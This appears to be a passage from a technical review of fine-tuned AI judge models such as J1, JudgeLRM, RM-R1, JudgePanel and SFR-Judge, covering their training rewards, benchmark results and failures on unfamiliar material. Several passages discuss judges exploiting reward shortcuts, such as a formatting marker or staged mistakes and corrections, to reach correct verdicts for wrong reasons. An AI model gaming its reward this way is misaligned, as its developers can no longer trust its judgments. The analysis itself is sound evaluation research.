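| Llama trained on R1's reasoning | 66.1 | 71.1 | 86.9 | 80.8 | 46.0 | 54.6 |
| EvalPlanner | 65.6 | 70.2 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 | 65.4 |
| J1 | 66.3 | 72.9 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0 | 76.5 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 68.9 | 71.7 |

J1 beats EvalPlanner by only about 12 pairs on JudgeBench. Its 2.7-point lead on the correctness part of PPE is more reliable because that set is much larger. At this model size, J1's online training is a modest improvement on EvalPlanner's two rounds of DPO.

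The difference is much larger at 8 billion parameters. J1 scored 42.0% on JudgeBench, while EvalPlanner scored 30.2%, below the 32.3% of the Llama model both started from.

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that J1 beats DeepSeek-R1 on questions without a checkable answer. J1 scores higher on RewardBench's harder chat questions (90.1% to 83.6%) and on its safety questions (91.9% to 86.4%). But DeepSeek-R1 is ahead on PPE's human preferences, the largest test of this kind in the table.

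### Tests of rewards and prompts

Whitehouse and colleagues also varied the training of the 8-billion-parameter J1:

| Variant | PPE, correctness | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a correct verdict | 59.2 | 85.7 | 42.0 | 73.4 | 48.3 |
| With a penalty for a wrong verdict | 59.1 | 85.4 | 44.9 | 70.8 | 42.0 |
| With a reward for correct format | 58.3 | 85.6 | 40.3 | 71.8 | 49.3 |
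| With a prompt to plan first | 58.9 | 85.8 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 50.2 |
| Without the penalty for drifting | 59.4 | 84.9 | 42.9 | 69.8 | 48.3 |
| With a bonus for varied output | 58.9 | 84.1 | 39.4 | 71.7 | 42.4 |

They conclude that rewarding correct verdicts alone works best.

In GRPO, the penalty for wrong verdicts in the second row should change nothing. If rewards of 1 and 0 become 1 and −1, the mean and standard deviation change with them, so the group with six correct judgments still gets +0.58 and −1.73. The first two rows are therefore two runs of the same training, unless outputs without a readable verdict received a different reward. They differ by 2.9 points on JudgeBench, 2.6 on RM-Bench and 6.3 on FollowBenchEval. Most other differences in the table are no larger, so they may well be chance. Only the bonus for varied output lowers all five scores.

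In its reasoning, J1 typically sets out criteria, writes its own reference answer, rechecks whether the answers are correct and compares them. Whitehouse and colleagues say the model learned these habits, but they prompted it to give criteria, a detailed comparison and, where helpful, a reference answer, so only the rechecking goes beyond the instructions. They did not test whether removing any one of the habits lowers accuracy.

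### JudgeLRM and RM-R1

Two other judges from the spring of 2025 were trained with GRPO on quite different data. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reused JudgeLM's training set, and *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gathered preference pairs on chat, safety, maths and code.

| | JudgeLRM | RM-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 to 32 billion parameters |
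| Training data | JudgeLM's 100,000 examples | about 72,000 preference pairs |
| Before reinforcement learning | nothing | supervised training on 8,700 reasoned judgments |
| Reward | points for format, winner and scores | 1 if correct, −1 if wrong |

JudgeLRM's reward depends on GPT-4's two scores as well as on the winner. A well-formed output earns 1 point. The right winner adds 2 and the wrong one costs 1.5. Matching both scores exactly adds 1, and coming within a total of two points adds 0.6 if the winner is right. A gap between the scores at least as large as GPT-4's adds 0.2, again only with the right winner. If GPT-4 gave 8 and 6, the totals are:

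| Judge's scores | Reward |
|---|---|
| 8 and 6 | 4.2 |
| 9 and 5 | 3.8 |
| 7 and 6 | 3.6 |
| 10 and 2 | 3.2 |
| 6 and 8 | −0.5 |

Unlike the ordinary supervised loss, this reward takes the scores' numerical values into account. Removing the points for close scores and a wide gap lowered agreement with people on PandaLM's test set from 78.3% to 75.8%.

On that test set, the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLRM beat both the same Qwen model after supervised training on the same data (73.6%) and GPT-4 (66.5%), whose scores it had trained on. On JudgeLM's own test, where GPT-4's verdicts count as correct, it beat the supervised model only narrowly, 83.7% to 82.0%. Reinforcement learning seems to have improved the model's judging more than its agreement with GPT-4.

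Chen, Hu and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from reasoning. They sorted PandaLM's questions into five domains and had a model rate how much reasoning each judgment needed. In domains that needed more reasoning, supervised training tended to help less, and JudgeLRM's lead over the supervised model was larger. The gains below are in points of F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

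| Domain | Judgments that need reasoning | Gain from supervised training | JudgeLRM's further lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 6.7% | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Social and professional networks | 11.5% | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| Search | 18.5% | 14.1 | 2.3 |
| Everyday life | 24.2% | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Entertainment | 28.7% | 5.6 | 4.5 |

This neat pattern rests on only five points, and the ratings are unreliable. One question asks for a solution of x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0, and the two answers are x = 2 and x = 0. The rating model rated the question as needing little reasoning and labeled x = 2 correct. Substituting 2 gives −20, so both answers are wrong, and all three human annotators had called it a tie. The two judges also differ in more than their training, because JudgeLRM reasons before it scores, while the supervised model appears to score first, based on a published example.

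JudgeLRM picked the same answer in both orders on 84.5% of pairs, compared with 83.6% for the finished JudgeLM of the same size. The published comparison lists 73.5% for JudgeLM, which is the result for the plain version trained on 3,500 examples.

RM-R1 gives better evidence about where reasoning helps. Its judge first classifies a question as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes weighted criteria and applies them. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself and then checks the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote example judgments to teach this process, but about a quarter reached the wrong verdict. OpenAI's o3 was given each faulty judgment with the right verdict and wrote a corrected version.

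Chen, Li and colleagues used the 32-billion-parameter model to compare this reward-based training with supervised training on verdicts alone. RMB is a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, 9,000 pairs | 88.8% | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Copied reasoning, 9,000 pairs | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% |
| Verdicts only, all pairs | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% |
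| Copied reasoning, then reinforcement learning, all pairs | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |

On RewardBench, reasoning made almost no difference. On RMB, imitating good reasoning from a few thousand examples produced most of the gain, while on RM-Bench reinforcement learning added more than imitation did. A teacher's explanations can therefore be worth imitating when the reasoning comes before the verdict and someone has checked that the verdict is right.

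In a test by Chen, Li and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone raised the untrained model's accuracy on RewardBench from 85.8% to 89.5%, about two-thirds of the gain from their full method, which reached 91.4%. They still call reinforcement learning alone insufficient. Nearly all the improvement was on reasoning, safety and hard chat questions, while accuracy on easy chat questions fell from 95.8% to 92.5%.

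The type of base model also matters. Starting from Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's score on RM-Bench from 79.1% to 83.9%, but lowered its score on RMB from 73.0% to 69.8%. At 7 billion parameters, the RMB score fell further, from 66.4% to 55.1%. Training in long reasoning seems to help a judge check maths and code, but to do little to help it predict which answers people find helpful.

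### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Rewarding the verdict also rewards any shortcut that leads to it. Chen, Li and colleagues inspected their largest source of pairs and found that in about 30% of it, the losing answers always contained a formatting marker that the winning answers lacked. They removed those pairs because a judge could have earned full reward by looking for the marker.

Most shortcuts are harder to see. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared models' reasoning with human solutions on maths problems and with human critiques on pairs of answers. Correct results with faulty reasoning were extremely rare in maths, because there are too many possible results to hit the right one by accident. They were frequent in pairwise judging, since a judge that guesses between two verdicts is right half the time.

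In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the task is to write ads, with a limit of 100, for a game called Tips. The human expert took the limit to mean characters. Answer A leaves out the game's name and exceeds the limit, and answer B is better. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. The reasoning from o3 included three of the expert's four points, among them the missing name and the exceeded limit. The reasoning from o3-mini included none of the four, and credited B for its emojis and for a heading that describes it as under 100 characters.

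One remedy is to reward the judge's reasons as well as its verdict. The training pairs come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explain their preferences. A model splits each explanation into separate points, and another model matches them one to one with the judge's list of reasons. The reward is the verdict reward multiplied by average precision, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing. Average precision is higher when the matching reasons are near the top of the judge's list. If the expert made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the judge's fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it is 0.16.

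With this reward, the share of points made by humans that the judge recovered rose from 25% to 37%, while training on verdicts alone lowered it. Accuracy was 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, about 3 and 7 percentage points higher than with verdict-only training. The rise to 37% may be somewhat inflated. Hong and colleagues later found that 918 of about 1,550 validation pairs in HelpSteer3 were exact copies of training pairs. If the test used such pairs, the judge could have memorised some of the reasons.

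### Showing the judge which criterion decided

Hong and colleagues attribute the problem to how GRPO distributes reward, giving every token in a judgment the same advantage. If a judge chooses the wrong criterion and then applies it carefully, training makes both the choice and the careful application less likely. In maths the criterion is obvious and only its application can go wrong, but when a judge compares stories, choosing between originality and factual accuracy as the criterion may decide the whole comparison.

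Their method, position-selective self-distillation, uses the sentence or two in which a human annotator explained a preference. One model plays two roles. As the student, it sees the question and the answers and writes a judgment. As the teacher, it also sees the annotator's reason and computes how probable each possible next token is at every position in the student's text. Training pulls the student's probabilities p toward the teacher's q by minimising

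Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)),

summed over the possible next tokens w and averaged over positions. The finished judge never needs the annotator's reason. Here, unlike in GRPO, the correction is different at each token, and it is concentrated where it should be. Passages that name and define criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens in a sample of judgments and 44.4% of the loss.

The annotator's reason can make the teacher more or less certain. In one case, the annotator called an answer difficult to read, and the teacher became almost certain that the next criterion should be "Readability". In another, the student gave "Originality" a probability of 83%, but the annotator had stressed verifiable facts, and the teacher spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity". Hong and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is low when one token dominates.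 They subtract the teacher's entropy from the student's at each position and train only on the 30% of positions where the result is lowest, which favours those where the teacher became less certain. Their idea is that training on a single preferred word encourages memorising, while training on several good alternatives teaches the student what the criterion means.

One paper compared three ways of training Qwen3-30B on the same pairs. The verdict-only method is Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

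| | Verdict reward | All positions | Selected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| RM-Bench, maths | 95.6% | 94.5% | 95.6% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| RewardBench 2, maths | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 92.4% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

The annotators' reasons helped most on tasks where the choice of criterion is open, while the verdict reward did as well or better on maths. When positions were not selected, the gains and losses cancelled out. Writers also seem to benefit from the new judge. In knockout tournaments to choose the best of eight pieces of creative writing, the new judge's picks beat a set of reference answers 63.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the verdict-trained judge's picks. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, decided the comparisons with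 the reference answers.

The explanation for why this selection works is less certain than the result. If the model gains understanding from training on uncertain positions, training on the opposite 30% should do clearly worse. It did with the 30-billion-parameter model (79.2%). With a 4-billion-parameter model, however, the opposite 30% averaged 78.4%, compared with 79.0% for the recommended selection and 77.7% for all positions. For that model, training on almost any subset near either extreme may have helped a little.

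The smaller judge also did better with the annotators' short reasons than with detailed criteria that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for each pair, averaging 79.0% instead of 77.7%. The criteria were nearly eight times as long as the reasons. The method depends on annotators stating what decided their choice, and Hong and colleagues have not tested it on models that reason at length.

### A panel in one judge

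In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward the course of the reasoning in another way. Several large models judged 20,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers. Three speakers gave separate verdicts, discussed them if they disagreed, and left unresolved cases to a final judge. *JudgePanel* kept the roughly 8,500 discussions that ended in the verdict people had voted for and trained Qwen3-14B to write all the parts of such a discussion itself.

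Reinforcement learning then used four rewards. The outcome reward is 1 for a correct final verdict, but a wrong one gets 0.7 if most speakers were right at the end of the discussion, 0.5 if most were right at the start, and 0.3 if at least one was. The other three rewards are for the quality of the discussion, whether it was worth having, and the format. For example, a discussion loses 0.3 if it turns a correct majority into a wrong verdict.

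Each reward has a target, and during training its weight grows when its average is below the target. Suppose the outcome reward has a weight of 5, an average of 0.75 and a target of 0.95. The gap is 0.20, so the program calculates a new weight of 5 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 5.5 and moves the current weight 70% of the way there, to 5.35. Weights shrink far more slowly when the average is above the target. The format reward can exceed its target of 0.99 by at most 0.01, which lowers its weight by less than 0.1% per update.

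| Training of Qwen3-14B | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 72.3% |
| Supervised, verdicts only | 87.8% | 76.3% |
| Supervised, one model's reasoning | 88.1% | 77.6% |
| Supervised, panel discussions | 89.5% | 83.8% |
| Panel discussions, then four rewards with adaptive weights | 91.3% | 87.5% |

The panel discussions were clearly better training text than a single model's reasoning, at least on RM-Bench. The effect of the rewards is less robust. When Qian and colleagues left out any one of the discussion, efficiency and format rewards, the judge scored between 88.2% and 89.0% on RewardBench, lower than the version without reinforcement learning. They did not test a plain verdict reward after the same supervised stage, so it is unclear whether the more elaborate rewards work better.

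The paper also reports that when a speaker changed its vote, the final verdict was right in 91.0% of cases on RewardBench, far above the 50% expected from random changes. But the judge was right in 91.3% of all cases, so the 91.0% figure alone is weak evidence that the discussion helps. It would count as evidence if the disputed pairs were harder than the others, which seems likely but was not measured. None of the rewards checks whether an argument is sound, so a model could learn to stage a mistake and its correction.

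Some of the published figures also conflict. On RM-Bench, the judge was reportedly right in both orders on 89.5% of pairs, but right in a single order on only 87.5%. Any pair it judged correctly in both orders would also count as correct in a single order, so the first figure can't be higher than the second unless they come from different runs.

In Qian and colleagues' comparison, the 7-billion-parameter version of JudgeLRM scored 76.3% on RewardBench and 55.8% on JudgeBench, slightly below the Qwen model it was trained from (78.8% and 57.7%).

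### The cost in tokens

J1's reasoning settles at about 500 tokens per pair, and its pointwise version's at 300 to 400 per answer. A score-first judge needs only two score tokens per pair. For 5,000 pairs, J1 generates about 2.5 million tokens, compared with 10,000 for the score-first judge, not counting the prompts. Judging each pair in both orders raises J1's total to about 5 million, and taking 32 votes per pair in one order raises it to about 80 million.

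Training multiplies the computation again. One pass through J1's 22,000 pairs, with five judgments for each pair in each order, produces 220,000 judgments, or roughly 110 million tokens. RM-R1 generates seven judgments for each of 64,000 prompts, each up to 8,192 tokens long. On eight H200 processors, JudgePanel's supervised training took about 2 hours and its reinforcement learning took about 22 hours.

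Qian and colleagues concede that a written panel discussion needs more tokens than ordinary reasoning, but they report times instead of token counts. Their 14-billion-parameter judge took 1.5 minutes for 100 pairs, compared with 2.9 minutes for the panel of separate models and 1.0 minute for Think-J, a reasoning judge with 32 billion parameters. Smaller models normally generate tokens faster, so the difference between their judge and Think-J is probably larger in tokens than in time.

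Allowing a judge to reason at greater length can make it more accurate. When Chen, Li and colleagues trained and tested a 14-billion-parameter judge with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, accuracy rose with the limit. But rewarding length did not improve JudgeLRM. When Chen, Hu and colleagues added a small reward for reasoning longer than 120 tokens, the model's agreement with people stayed at 78.3% and its F1 score fell from 75.1 to 71.3.

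## Testing the judge, on familiar and unfamiliar material

Fine-tuned judges usually do best on test pairs from the same source as their training pairs. To learn how a judge will perform on other material, a developer needs questions, answers and instructions unlike those in the training data. The developer also needs a scoring method that reveals failures on uncommon verdicts.

### Scoring three verdicts

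Agreement, also called accuracy, is the number of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the label, divided by the total number of pairs. It can hide a complete failure on the rarest verdict, which is usually the tie. Precision, recall and F1 avoid this because they apply to one verdict at a time. For ties:

- precision P is the share of the judge's tie verdicts that are correct;
- recall R is the share of the pairs labelled as ties that the judge also calls ties;
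- F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high.

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three F1 scores, so ties count as much as wins however rare they are.

Suppose people label 100 pairs, and answer 1 wins 45, answer 2 wins 45, and 10 are ties. Judge X never declares a tie. Judge Y declares 14 ties, 6 of them correctly. Both judges spread their other mistakes evenly over the two answers.

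| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when answer 1 wins | 41 of 45 | 38 of 45 |
| Correct when answer 2 wins | 41 of 45 | 38 of 45 |
| Correct on ties | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 82% |
| F1 for each kind of win | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| F1 for ties | 0 | 0.50 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The two judges have the same accuracy, although judge X can't recognise a tie. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, prefer Cohen's kappa to accuracy when some labels are more common than others, because it corrects for chance agreement. In this example, kappa is almost the same for both judges, so it can't replace F1.

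Real judges show the same pattern. On JudgeLM's validation pairs, Zhu and colleagues found that PandaLM-7B agreed with GPT-4 68.6% of the time but had an F1 of only 39.4 out of 100. JudgeLM-7B agreed 81.1% of the time and had an F1 of 72.2.

### Did JudgeLM exceed human agreement?

Zhu and colleagues say that JudgeLM's agreement exceeds 90% and surpasses agreement between humans. The first figure, 90.06%, is how often the plain 33-billion-parameter model agreed with GPT-4, its teacher, on questions from the same collection as its training data. The finished model stayed just below 90%. The human figure, 82%, comes from a footnote and is the highest agreement between people on MT-Bench. The two figures come from different questions, answers and labels. A model can also agree with GPT-4 more often than two people agree with each other and still not be a better judge than either person.

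Agreement with a teacher model can be a poor measure of how well a model judges. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran a later version of GPT-4 on JudgeLM's test, and it matched the labels of the older GPT-4, JudgeLM's teacher, in 84.2% of cases. JudgeLM-33B matched them more often, but it seems unlikely to be the better judge.

On JudgeLM's own pairs, the 33B model matched one person's labels more often than a second person did. This is better evidence for the claim, although many of those pairs were probably easy.

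On PandaLM's human-labelled test, JudgeLM-33B scored 75.18%. This is a harder test of generalisation, because Zhu and colleagues count 49% of its questions as belonging to categories missing from JudgeLM's data, such as business and summarising. For this mix of verdicts, the kappa among PandaLM's annotators corresponds to 91% to 93% agreement. That range overstates human agreement, because the test leaves out the pairs on which the annotators disagreed most, but even allowing for this, JudgeLM fell well short of it.

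JudgeLM-33B beat GPT-4's published score of 66.5% on this test. But Huang and colleagues measured 75.8% for the later GPT-4, and 69.0% for PandaLM-7B, whose published score was 59.3%. PandaLM had not changed, so much of the difference between its two scores probably comes from how the researchers ran the test, including PandaLM's rule of recording a tie when its verdicts in the two answer orders conflict. JudgeLM's lead over its teacher may therefore depend on the test procedure and the version of GPT-4.

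Zhu and colleagues also tested JudgeLM on ToxicChat, a set of chatbot messages labelled as toxic or harmless. JudgeLM-33B classified 89.7% of the messages correctly, and GPT-4 88.1%. The published precision and recall imply that only about one message in eight was toxic, so labelling every message harmless would have been about 87% accurate. The F1 scores, 60.3 for JudgeLM and 60.9 for GPT-4, are better evidence that JudgeLM roughly matched its teacher, GPT-4, on an unfamiliar task.

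### Four judges on each other's tests

Huang and colleagues ran each of four released judges on all four test sets: JudgeLM-7B, PandaLM-7B, Auto-J-13B and the first Prometheus, which grades single answers. They changed the prompts only as much as each format required. The first three columns of the table give agreement with the labels, and the last gives the correlation with GPT-4's grades.

| | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Auto-J's pairs | Prometheus's grades |
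|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| Prometheus-13B, grading each answer | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4, later version | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

They conclude that every judge does best on the format it was trained on and much worse on the others. This is clearly true when a judge switches between comparing and grading. Prometheus was nearly useless when asked to compare two answers, and did better when it graded each answer and a program compared the grades. JudgeLM and PandaLM were not trained to grade, and their grades followed GPT-4's only loosely.

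Testing judges on a different collection of pairs hurt their performance less. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM, and Auto-J beat it by three points. Auto-J, the only one of the four trained in both formats, was also the best of the three pairwise judges at grading.

All four did poorly on longer conversations because they had been trained only on single questions. On MT-Bench conversations with several turns, they scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

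### Polished mistakes

LLMBar is a collection of answer pairs that tests whether a judge picks the answer that follows the instruction. It has one set of ordinary pairs and four adversarial sets, in which the wrong answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. Huang and colleagues also tested DeBERTa, a small model that classifies text and cannot write explanations.

| Set of pairs | JudgeLM-7B | PandaLM-7B | Auto-J-13B | DeBERTa | GPT-4 |
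|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 62.0% | 93.5% |
| Neighbor | 23.1% | 16.5% | 20.9% | 26.9% | 64.2% |
| GPTInst | 26.1% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 42.4% | 76.6% |
| GPTOut | 46.8% | 42.6% | 46.8% | 55.3% | 76.6% |
| Manual | 28.3% | 26.1% | 23.9% | 34.8% | 75.0% |

On every adversarial set, the fine-tuned language models scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. Judges that can declare ties might have lost some points by doing so, but scores near 20% suggest that they mostly chose the polished, incorrect answer. Their high scores on familiar pairs may partly reflect the same preference, since in ordinary data the more fluent and detailed answer is often the better one.

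### Instructions without effect

Huang and colleagues next asked the judges to assess factual accuracy alone. On the question-and-answer part of the HaluEval test, Auto-J scored 58.3% with a prompt about factual errors and 59.6% with its ordinary prompt. Prometheus scored 47.9% and 48.9%. Huang and colleagues infer that the judges had lost the general ability to understand instructions.

The paper's own results include an exception on SALAD-Bench, a safety test, where the adapted prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%. So at least one judge responded to a changed instruction, though its accuracy remained below GPT-4's 98.8%.

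Changing the form of the output worked even less well. When Huang and colleagues told JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain themselves before giving a verdict, both kept to the format they had learned. The commercial models could follow that request, and doing so greatly improved their results. Adding solved examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's pairs from 68.2% to 41.1% and left PandaLM's unchanged. Examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 75.8% to 64.9%, although Huang and colleagues say that examples greatly improved the commercial models.

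### Are fine-tuned judges only classifiers?

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turned these language models into task-specific classifiers, programs that sort inputs into fixed categories and work only on inputs like their training data. To test this, they trained three models on each judge's data. The first was Vicuna-7B, which wrote its verdict as text. The second was Vicuna-7B with a new output layer that could only choose a label or a number. The third was DeBERTa, which is about 20 times smaller.

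| Training and test data | Vicuna, writing | Vicuna, choosing | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, accuracy | 82.44% | 82.16% | 81.30% |
| JudgeLM, F1 | 71.8 | 70.1 | 68.3 |
| PandaLM, accuracy | 72.37% | 70.87% | 72.27% |
| PandaLM, F1 | 60.8 | 60.3 | 51.8 |
| Auto-J, agreement | 47.6% | 46.8% | 31.7% |
| Prometheus, correlation | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

On JudgeLM's pairs, DeBERTa, a tiny classifier, came within about a point of a language model. On PandaLM's, it matched the language model's accuracy, but its F1 was nine points lower, probably because it missed more of the ties. It did poorly on Auto-J's data, possibly because it could read only 512 tokens and many of those cases are longer.

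The three models also made similar judgments. Using one model's verdicts as the labels for another gave F1 scores of 83 to 85, compared with about 65 when either was matched with GPT-4. Huang and colleagues treat this as further evidence that all three are classifiers. But three models trained on the same labels should make similar judgments even if they have learned to judge well.

Equal scores on familiar data also can't show that two models would fail in the same way on unfamiliar data. LLMBar provides better evidence, because the language models should have beaten DeBERTa on its adversarial pairs if they had kept their broader understanding, and they did not. The description "task-specific classifier" therefore seems about right for judges trained on one template and one kind of output. Fine-tuning may not always have this effect. These models were from 2023, and Auto-J's results already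 hinted that more varied training helps.

### Judges trained on many tasks

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the fullest reply in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, the paper behind SFR-Judge. They trained models with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters on 680,000 pairs, each containing a better and a worse output. The tasks were comparing two answers, grading single answers, answering yes-or-no questions about them, and "response deduction", in which the model reads a judgment and reconstructs the answers it was about. Some of the data consisted of verdicts without explanations, so that the words of an explanation would not dilute the training on the verdict itself.

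Training without the bare verdicts lowered the 8-billion-parameter judge's average on seven collections of pairs from 80.9% to 76.3%. Leaving out response deduction lowered it by only 0.6 points. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the judge averaged 73.2%, little better than the untrained Llama model's 71.3%.

SFR-Judge largely overcomes the problem of format, at least for formats it was trained on. The 70-billion-parameter version averaged 84.3% on pairs, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4o, and about equalled GPT-4o at grading and at yes-or-no questions. More than half of its lead on pairs came from the Llama model it started from, which scored 80.8% with the same prompts before this training. On six of the seven collections, each score is the better of two runs with the answers in different orders. This inflates every judge's score, but probably GPT-4o's more, because its verdicts changed more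 often between runs.

The results on polished mistakes are also encouraging. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, most of which come from LLMBar, SFR-Judge-70B scored 84.8% and the 8B version 77.7%, compared with 56.1% for JudgeLM-7B in Zhu and colleagues' own test. On EvalBiasBench, another set of misleading pairs, SFR-Judge-8B scored 85.0% and GPT-4o 76.3%. The EvalBiasBench result is weaker evidence, because SFR-Judge's training data included OffsetBias, a dataset from the same researchers as the benchmark.

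SFR-Judge-70B's one remaining weakness was on EvalBiasBench questions that refer to material the user forgot to attach, such as an article to summarise. The better answer asks for the missing material. SFR-Judge-70B chose that answer in only 38.5% of these cases, while GPT-4o did so in 76.9%.

It is harder to tell whether SFR-Judge follows changed instructions. Wang and colleagues tried three styles of prompt, and its average score on pairs moved by less than a point. They count this as flexibility, but Huang and colleagues had seen similar stability in Auto-J and counted it as a failure to follow the prompt. These results fit either reading, and telling them apart requires a test with instructions that should change the verdict.

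Later projects, such as FARE, have continued in this direction. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges of images and text often did better when trained on many tasks together than on each alone, though a single-task model did slightly better on one safety test. Varied training does not remove all the difficulty of new material. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that every judge they tested did somewhat worse on questions it had not seen in training. They also warn that a judge trained on answers from today's models may have to assess answers from future ones.

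### What the benchmarks test

JudgeBench tests whether a judge can recognise a correct answer to a hard question about knowledge, reasoning, maths or code. It barely tests judgements of taste or tone. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning with 2,985 pairs, but the best judges have scored above 90% on it since 2024, so it no longer separates them well. Its successor, RewardBench 2, mostly asks for the best of four answers, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. It includes factuality, precise instructions, maths and safety.

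*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, which has 2,000 pairs of answers based on a supplied text. In one example, the user asks who has the first pick in this year's NBA draft, and the text is about the 2015 draft. Both answers name the Minnesota Timberwolves, but one adds a claim about 2018 that isn't in the text, so the other should win.

The judge has to apply four criteria in a fixed order. It first checks whether refusing to answer was appropriate, then whether the answers stick to the text, then which is more complete, and finally which is more concise. A later criterion counts only if the answers are equal on the earlier ones. Eight sets of about 250 pairs test these steps for questions and summaries.

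The table shows some of the highest published scores, with a few older judges for comparison. The figures for JudgeBench and ContextualJudgeBench are position-consistent accuracy.

| | Type | JudgeBench | RewardBench | ContextualJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-70B | fine-tuned | 54.7% | 93.3% | 39.6% |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B | fine-tuned | 47.7% | 90.0% | 41.9% |
| SFR-Judge-70B | fine-tuned | – | 92.7% | 51.4% |
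| FARE-20B | fine-tuned | 64.3% | – | – |
| JudgePanel, 14B | fine-tuned | 68.0% | 91.3% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | prompted | 46.9% | 84.5% | 47.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | prompted | 70.3% | – | – |
| o1 | prompted | – | – | 55.3% |
| GPT-5 | prompted | 84.9% | – | – |

JudgePanel, from August 2026, is the most recent of the fine-tuned judges. It scored 74.5% on JudgeBench when Qian and colleagues showed it each pair of answers in only one order. The 84.9% for GPT-5 comes from Xu and colleagues' FARE paper of October 2025, and newer general models probably score higher. So on hard questions with a correct answer, small fine-tuned judges have come close to much larger open models but remain far behind the best commercial ones.

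Small score differences between papers mean little. Qian and colleagues used 620 JudgeBench pairs, while the FARE figures are consistent with a set of 350. Even on RewardBench, Skywork-Critic-70B scored 93.3% in one comparison and 90.5% in another, and the DeepSeek-GRM judge scored 86.0% and 79.2%. RewardBench scores also poorly predict the other results in the table. Skywork-Critic, for example, has the highest RewardBench score but does worse than an untuned Llama at judging answers based on a text.

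Qian and colleagues also gave JudgePanel a small add-on for each benchmark, trained on 200 to 500 labelled cases from related datasets. This raised its single-order JudgeBench score to 77.9% and its RewardBench score to 93.3%. So a few hundred familiar examples can still help a judge that has already had much broader training.

### Where context defeats the judge

The scores on the individual sets of ContextualJudgeBench are more informative than the average score. When the supplied text contained the answer, SFR-Judge-70B correctly rejected a refusal in 87.6% of pairs. When the text did not contain it, the judge correctly preferred the refusal in only 32.4%. Llama 3.1 70B, without the judge training, scored 48.0% on the same pairs, so training seems to have strengthened a preference for substantive answers, even invented ones. The same preference would explain the failures on missing attachments.

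Training helped elsewhere. On concise answers to questions, SFR-Judge-70B scored 44.7%, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 15.7% and o1 15.3%.

Judges often reached the correct verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-4o checked the explanations of six judges, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points when a verdict counted as correct only if the judge had applied the right criterion. Telling the judges which single criterion to use helped only slightly. Combining ten votes per pair also helped only slightly, so more computation evidently can't make up for a skill that the judge lacks.

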